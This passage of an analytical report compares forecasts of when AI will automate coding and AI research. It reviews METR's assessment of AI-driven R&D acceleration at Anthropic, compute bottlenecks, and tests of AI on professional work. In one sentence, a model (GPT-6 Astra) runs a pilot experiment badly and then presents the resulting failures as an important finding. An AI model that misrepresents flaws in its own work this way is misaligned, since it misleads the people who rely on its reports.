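Here $u_0$ is today's uplift, $u_{AC}$ is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and $d$ is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put $u_0$ at 2, $u_{AC}$ at 20 and $d$ at five months. These values give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

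These inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's surveys of its own employees suggested an uplift of 4 by spring 2026 and a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model. Those values give a date of mid-2027. An earlier METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 and keeping Kokotajlo's other values gives spring 2029.

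A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, which is that a tool could make programmers 20 times faster and still be useless without a programmer. The full version simply assumes otherwise, because its curve for the share of coding AI can do is designed to pass 100 percent at some level of ability.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which the group found mildly encouraging. This agreement should add little confidence, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three calculations and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

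### How the dates have moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November forecasts are for a harder milestone than the earlier ones, so comparing the dates understates the change. These forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, a condition the group made explicit in August.

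The December dates were later than those of the group's previous model, which had put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028. That delay of three to five years came mostly from better modeling of AI's effect on research, and much less from new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the reversal in April to METR's revised tasks, to new models that continued the fast trend, and to the strength of Opus 4.6. After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one year.

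Individual medians don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Lifland's 80 percent interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### A version with eight parameters

By METR's count the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with eight to see whether its conclusions survived simplification. It has no time horizon and no separate research taste. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, and software efficiency S improves according to

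$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks left to them, so automating 99 percent of tasks multiplies the effective workforce by 100. Because the exponent α is at most 0.35, this raises research output at most fivefold, and most of the growth in output comes from compute.

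Kwa's median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, and a rough calculation shows why. He assumed that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that going from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Using the middle of both ranges, 99 percent automation requires about 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Varying only the second assumption across its range gives 3.3 to 9.3. At his starting rates, software improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, which together add 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. Growth at that pace would supply the 6.3 orders by late 2031. The date moves later because compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029 and ideas become harder to find, which automation only partly offsets.

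The result depends most on how much effective compute each step of automation takes and on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Kwa thinks both would have to turn out unfavourably to delay 99 percent automation past 2036, unless progress stalls or governments or companies deliberately slow it. The argument is persuasive if the S-shaped curve is right, but nobody has tested the curve, because AI did too little AI research before 2025 to provide the data.

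### GATE and investment

The earlier models all take the future growth of compute as an input, whereas GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates it. Like Davidson's model, GATE starts from a brain-based training requirement and a gap between partial and full automation. Simulated investors then decide how much to spend on chips and research based on the returns from automation, and very rapid expansion costs extra.

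GATE's approach is the most natural way to model an investment boom funded by its own revenue, which the other models leave out. Its weakness is its brain-based compute requirement, because modeling investment carefully can't correct an error in that estimate. With its median settings, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for full automation, in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

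| Model | Main inputs | Threshold | Central date | What moves the date most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | One company's R&D compute | One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033, or 2029 without a slowdown | Future growth in compute |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Compute, staff, AI coding, time horizons | Automated Coder | Late 2030 with Lifland's inputs, 2032 after his adjustments | Whether horizon doublings get easier |
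| METR's eight-parameter model, February 2026 | Compute, staff, share of tasks automated | 99% of AI research | 2032 | Compute needed for each step of automation |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | The same as in December, with coding uplift and revenue | Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 | Probably today's uplift and its doubling time |
| GATE, 2025 | Investment, compute, automation of the economy | Full automation | 2034 | Probably the training requirement, as in Davidson's model |

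The dates from Whitfill's study are for a one-month horizon, which may come well before full automation of coding, so they can't be compared directly with the others. The models are also not independent. Kwa's model simplifies the AI Futures Model, which began as an extrapolation of METR's data, and Becker works at METR.

### The forecasts against 2026

Opus 4.6 is one clean test of these trends, since METR measured it after most of them had been fitted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 appeared just under a year later. If the best horizon had doubled every 196 days, the long-run rate, it would have reached 3.4 hours by then. METR estimated 12 hours, with a wide interval that still excludes 3.4. Doubling every 131 days gives 6.2 hours and doubling every 89 days gives 15, both inside the interval. The fast trend since 2024, with its 89-day doubling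 time, therefore predicted 2026 best, at least for as long as METR could still measure horizons.

Whitfill's model did worse. It follows the long-run trend until about 2028, so it too implied a horizon of three to four hours. The error matters mainly because horizons began growing faster without a matching rise in compute growth. For horizons to double every 89 days at a slope of 0.454, effective compute would have to grow more than 500-fold a year. The recent rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index implied a similar and equally implausible rate. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably lengthened horizons in a way that a fixed slope can't represent. If that was a one-time gain, horizon growth could track compute growth again, and the predicted delays would still be roughly right, but from a higher starting point.

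The AI Futures Model predicted horizons more accurately but also underestimated their growth. In December 2025, it estimated that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would grow to about 7 hours by February 2026, which is inside the interval but well below 12 hours.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

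The largest surprise came in autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Kwa's model would also have underestimated it. With middle values for the model's inputs, AI makes software progress only about 1.2 times as fast by November 2026, and the figure reaches 1.8 only if every relevant input takes its fastest value.

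If the estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up is right, AI began to speed up research sooner than either model allowed. All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Simple extrapolations of research taste, uplift and Anthropic's figures on automation put the researcher's arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when the group keeps only the simulations that match the estimated speed-up.

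That last date deserves the least trust because it comes from simulations that the forecasters considered very unlikely in August. A model that gave the present so little probability may have the wrong structure as well as the wrong inputs. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The new forecasts depend heavily on one organisation's judgement about one company, with a range wide enough to include a speed-up that would have been unremarkable under the old model. This evidence is a reason to forecast earlier dates, but probably not to move them as far as the AI Futures Project did.

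## Whether AI research by AI can replace growth in compute

If AI takes over more of the research that improves algorithms, effective compute could keep rising quickly even after physical compute slows down. The standard growth rate of effective compute is 15 times a year, of which better methods contribute a factor of three. If flat spending cut the growth of physical compute to 1.5 times a year, methods would have to improve tenfold a year to keep the total at 15. On a logarithmic scale, that is about twice their usual pace:

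| Growth in physical compute per year | Gain from methods needed for 15-fold growth | Pace of methods, compared with threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.0 |
| 2.5 times | 6 times | 1.6 |
| 1.5 times | 10 times | 2.1 |
| None | 15 times | 2.5 |

METR's investigation of Anthropic provides the best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up research this much. How long such a speed-up could last without more chips depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

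### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and counts of code. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data.

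METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's capability index, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

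Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could say that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That is much harder to say once the unreleased internal models are added to the graph. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026.

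METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but the growth in compute had not sped up. Because progress accelerated while compute was still growing, the finding doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore multiplies progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is the figure the AI Futures Project used in November.

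AI's share seems to have been much smaller when the acceleration began. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. AI's contribution would therefore have had to grow very quickly during 2026, and there is some sign that it did. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none, according to Anthropic figures cited by Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

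Staff gave much higher figures for their own work in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

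### How far to trust the estimate

The biggest problem is that outsiders can't check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made checking harder, but said details of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say by how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access.

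AECI also covers mostly well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated practical gains. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's scores have not begun rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

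Toby Ord attributes part of the acceleration in the AECI graph to Mythos's much larger training run, since a larger run usually brings a one-time gain. After allowing for that gain, he finds progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. This is a good objection to the graph, though 1.4 is still within METR's range. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. That may well be true, but the public would have to trust evidence it can't see. If AI caused 80 percent of Ord's smaller acceleration, it makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

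Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when one compares its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. Mowshowitz prefers the second explanation and thinks it is right to compare Claude with earlier Claude models. The difference matters for forecasting the frontier because a company can catch up with the leader without the leader getting faster. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but the check convinced him.

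Anthropic's position has moved towards METR's. Its safety policy sets a threshold of two years of progress made in one year, plausibly because of AI. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than twofold, though METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic states in the latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has now crossed the threshold.

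### What the other laboratories report

Nobody has published a comparable investigation of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the evidence about them is mostly their own statements. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. According to The Indian Express, it is still working towards a model that can do AI research, which it aims to have by March 2028.

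In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

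Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because AI can do a lot of the work while the total pace stays the same. AI's contribution could also have grown in the meantime. The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on a measured index, while the later one is an interview remark.

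The laboratories may differ. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's investigation, judged Google DeepMind's models much worse than Anthropic's at coding and machine-learning research, and guessed that AI sped up DeepMind's work much less. The same essay estimated that AI sped up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but AI progress by only about 1.15. DeepMind's figures fit that pattern, in which AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve noticeably faster.

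Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical overall. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predict. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. His argument therefore can't refute METR's finding, but it does make applying that finding to the rest of the industry risky.

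### How much faster researchers would have to work

AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. First, part of progress comes from physical compute, which AI researchers don't speed up. If physical compute grows at a continuous rate $g_C$ and methods at $g_A$, doubling the total means that methods must improve faster by a factor of

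$$m = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

At the standard rates, m is 3.5. If methods normally improve tenfold a year, it is 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour increases, research output rises with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to increase 4- to 9-fold to double or triple research output. Cotra means that the same people would work 4 to 9 times as fast. Hiring 4 to 9 times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams hinder each other's work.

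Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls.

The third correction could be far larger. Under Davidson's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research doubles algorithmic efficiency 1.25 times. At the standard growth rates, six months of doubled progress would leave methods 3.9 times better than otherwise. Keeping up that pace would then take about 100 times the labour. Nobody at Anthropic reports a gain like that, so something in the calculation must be wrong. The difficulty of finding new ideas may rise more slowly than Davidson thought, labour may matter more than compute, or AI may account for less of the acceleration than METR believes. METR wrote that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would make a marked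 acceleration surprising.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more optimistic about labour. Its best guess is that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if employees worked four times as fast. Weighting labour and compute equally makes progress only 1.4 times as fast at the standard rates, or 1.6 times as fast if methods improve tenfold a year.

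Some forecasters have tried to infer the speed-up from the volume of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and found that all of them imply researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

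Suppose, as an extreme case, that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each takes half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only double the other work, and would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by trying an idea instead of thinking about it for a week. If code and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree, eight times the code means about 2.8 times the research. But a comment on Kwa's note describes a team that tests more product ideas than before and finds good ones about as often. Much of the extra code may have been for ideas that weren't worth trying when code took longer to write.

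### Experiments as the bottleneck

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has one adjustable number for how well they replace each other. With equal starting weights, it is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

R is research output, L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, all set to 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If AI multiplies labour while the compute for experiments stays fixed, output changes as follows:

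| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below one, compute limits research output however much labour is added. If it is above one, more labour can eventually replace growth in compute. But at an elasticity of 0.8, the limit is 16 times today's output, which would be more than enough to transform AI research. An elasticity slightly below one would therefore hardly matter for the next few years.

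The elasticity matters more for whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so labour grows in proportion to the efficiency of algorithms. Progress then speeds up if

$$a \times r > 1$$

Here r is Davidson's measure of how strongly research improves algorithms, and a is the percentage by which research output rises when labour rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of one, a stays at 0.5, so Davidson's r of 1.25 gives a product of r and a of 0.63, and progress slows down. With a higher elasticity, a approaches one as labour becomes plentiful, the product approaches 1.25, and progress accelerates. With a lower elasticity, a falls towards zero and progress becomes very slow. The value of r is also uncertain. If it were 2.5, the value from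 Davidson's image-recognition data, progress would accelerate even with an elasticity of one.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was about 2.6, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could run, it was about zero, which means labour can hardly replace compute at all. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But frontier models also grew, so the companies could not run correspondingly more experiments at full size.

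Data from four companies over ten years is limited evidence, and none of those companies had the sudden abundance of labour that AI might bring. Most forecasting models assume a value for the elasticity. Cotra's calculation uses an elasticity of one, while the study of compute slowdowns by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker left labour out of its main model.

Which of Whitfill and Wu's two measures to use depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. People who expect compute to be a bottleneck argue that they often can't, because small experiments can mislead. If they are right, ten times as many AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

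The best reply is that good researchers waste less compute. They find bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and choose better experiments, and each improvement in efficiency reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. Companies also partly choose how large their frontier models are. If Anthropic had used all its chips of late 2025 for experiments, it could have run about 120 experiments of $10^{26}$ FLOP in a year, each using more compute than the training of most of its 2026 models. By Whitfill and Wu's second measure, a company that buys more chips without making its models larger can run more experiments per researcher.

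That reply works for Anthropic today because it already has the chips, but it can move compute from one use to another only once. AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete for compute with experiments and paying users. A company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would have to decide how many of the researchers to shut down to free chips for their experiments.

People who doubt the bottleneck can point to METR, which saw no evidence of limits in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, METR was looking at a company whose compute was growing fast.

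### What is left of forecasts based on physical compute

Slower growth in compute would reduce progress directly, through smaller training runs, and indirectly, through fewer experiments. The table below assumes that spending is flat, so physical compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year. It also assumes that AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, that AI causes 80 percent of any acceleration, and that this effect lasts. The last column further assumes an elasticity of one, Davidson's r of 1.25, and that annual growth in experimental compute falls from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.5.

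| Anthropic's pace compared with the old one | Growth in effective compute per year, experiments unaffected | Growth per year with fewer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up from AI | 4.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 8 times | 4.5 times |
| 2 times (METR's central figure) | 27 times | 15 times |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 99 times | 54 times |

If METR's central figure is right and holds for other leading companies, AI could roughly replace the growth lost to flat spending. If the low figure is right, AI would make up for only part of the loss. The assumption that the effect lasts is the most doubtful, because AI would have to keep speeding up researchers by ever larger factors as ideas became harder to find.

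Forecasts for the next year or two that extrapolate physical compute and assume a fixed gain from methods are therefore probably too late. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, now says he was seriously wrong. For the 2030s, growth in physical compute remains much more important than METR's result might suggest, because Anthropic's acceleration happened while its chip supply was still expanding. Expecting rapid progress to continue for many years on a nearly fixed stock of chips assumes an elasticity of at least about one, and the only direct estimates are 2.6 and zero.

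## How much cognitive work present systems can do

AI research suits AI unusually well, because much of it is code and the companies doing it know their own models. Davidson's scale covers all cognitive work, so placing the systems of late 2026 on it takes broader evidence. People often confuse three measures. Tests show which tasks AI can do when they are set up well, usage data show how much work people give it, and cost comparisons show whether it does that work for less than a person would. A company may have no use for a task AI does perfectly, and it may give AI plenty of work that an employee then has to fix.

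### Whole tasks in tests

Epoch AI built one of the stricter tests from its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the next versions also fell short.

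A pass rate of zero slightly understates what AI can do at Epoch AI. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task. If a test excludes the tasks AI has mastered, AI will look short of automation however capable it becomes.

Other tests cover more kinds of work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* report recent company results. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues gives older results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects.

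| Test | Work it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Five kinds of work at a research group | 65% of requirements met, no task acceptable |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions about real spreadsheets and reports | GPT-6.2 Astra right on all five attempts for 62.5% of questions |
| GDPval v2 | Long projects in consulting, finance and design | GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra |
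| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields | 2.5% automated by the best agent, 1.7% by GPT-5 |

The Remote Labor Index tested models of the GPT-5 generation, so its results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the reasons for failure are still informative. In about 46 percent of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in another 36 percent, the files were incomplete or malformed. A grader who gave partial credit would have scored many of these projects well above zero. Such differences in grading are a large part of why AI appears able to do most office work on some tests and almost none on others.

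GDPval v2 is OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, a test of professional work. A gain of 6.2 points on it shows that models are still improving at this work, but doesn't measure how much of the work they can do to a professional standard.

None of these percentages is a position on Davidson's scale, because none of the tests weights every task by pay. GDPval comes closest, since it covers fields selected by their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this way of selecting fields a mistake. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for comparing frontier models, but it is the wrong sample for Davidson's question because people also earn a great deal in the omitted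 fields.

### Work that AI does in practice

The highest figure for real use comes from Anthropic. Infobae reports that, by the company's R&D Automation Index, Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in more than 90 percent. The company counted over 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once.

If the work Claude led took no human time, and people spent the time they saved on everything else, Anthropic would get 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much done. This is an upper limit on the gain from the work Claude leads, because people still supervise it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. Claude's help with the remaining work adds to this gain.

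Claims Journal (2025) reported that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, often with full delegation of a task. This older, much-quoted figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. It is a share of Claude's usage, so it doesn't measure how much of companies' work Claude does. For a later edition, covering November 2025, Anthropic (2026) added measures of autonomy, task complexity and success. These are based on Claude's answers to questions about anonymised conversations, so they rely partly on Claude's assessment of its own work.

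Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording, and made them three times as fast. METR trusts the value estimates more, because speed estimates can include work that people would not have done without AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not have been worth a week's work.

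Taken literally, a multiplier of 1.4 means that 29 percent of the value these people produce depends on AI, and a multiplier of 2 means that half does. Both shares would be well past 20 percent, but they include work AI only helps with as well as work it automates. The sample is also far from typical, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded and half of the participants regularly used Claude Code. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

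Adoption outside technical work is slower but rising. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* cites a McKinsey survey in which 40 percent of respondents from large organisations reported scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. It also reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, while humans used 1.4 trillion. More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens were text they were rereading, which is a reason to distrust token counts as a measure of work.

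### Whether AI is cheaper than people

Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for roughly 3 percent of what a human would cost, and that this percentage hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. Ord had pointed out that it could rise if the cost of running the best agents grew faster than their time horizons, which would make AI less competitive with people even as its measured ability improved.

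Three percent looks decisive until one adds the cost of checking. Suppose a task costs h when a person does it. AI attempts it for a, a person checks the result for c, and the AI succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the person does the task from scratch. Using AI saves money only if

$$a + c < p\,h$$

If a is 3 percent of h and p is 50 percent, using AI is worthwhile only when checking its work costs less than 47 percent of what doing the task costs. Checking a program that has good automatic tests usually meets this condition. A legal argument may take nearly as long to check as to write, in which case AI with a 50 percent success rate isn't worth using even if it is free.

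METR (2026) measured what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in about two years.

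METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Answers from two of the most active contributors implied about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran AI agents starting from a March 2026 record, with budgets of about $10,000 each for tokens and the chips used in experiments. Apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, and the longest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

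By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had spent around $6,700 for each percent of improvement, more than twice the human price. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only some kinds of improvement, so it finds those quickly and then little else, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a better setup would make the agents cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the best result much.

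The human price is a rough guess from two interviews, and the agents worked alone, which isn't how most researchers use them. METR also didn't test Fable 5 or anything newer. Still, the result is more consistent with the 3 percent figure than it first appears, because AI is very cheap for the tasks it can do, but spending more on it completes few of the others. METR expects the measure to stop working eventually, when returns to extra spending on agents no longer diminish faster than returns to extra spending on people. If that happened throughout AI research, the research would be automated by many companies' definitions.

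### Whether more training compute would help

Hong and colleagues found that AI did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Some open-ended work also can't be graded quickly. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a test in which Fable 5.2 was asked to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a first newsletter for equipment sellers, but only a year of sales could show whether the idea was good.

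The best evidence that training compute helps comes from families of models trained with the same methods, and it covers tasks that a program can score. For messy tasks, the evidence is mainly comparisons between generations of models. When Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job at Epoch AI, AI failed every task. The best models now meet 65 percent of the requirements on a wider set of tasks. This clear progress can't be credited to compute alone, because the newer models also had different data and more reinforcement learning.

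**Reliability.** GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on single attempts could be anywhere from 62.5 percent, if it always fails the remaining questions, to 91 percent, if every question is equally difficult. The five-attempt result is the one that matters to an employer who needs to trust the answer without checking it.

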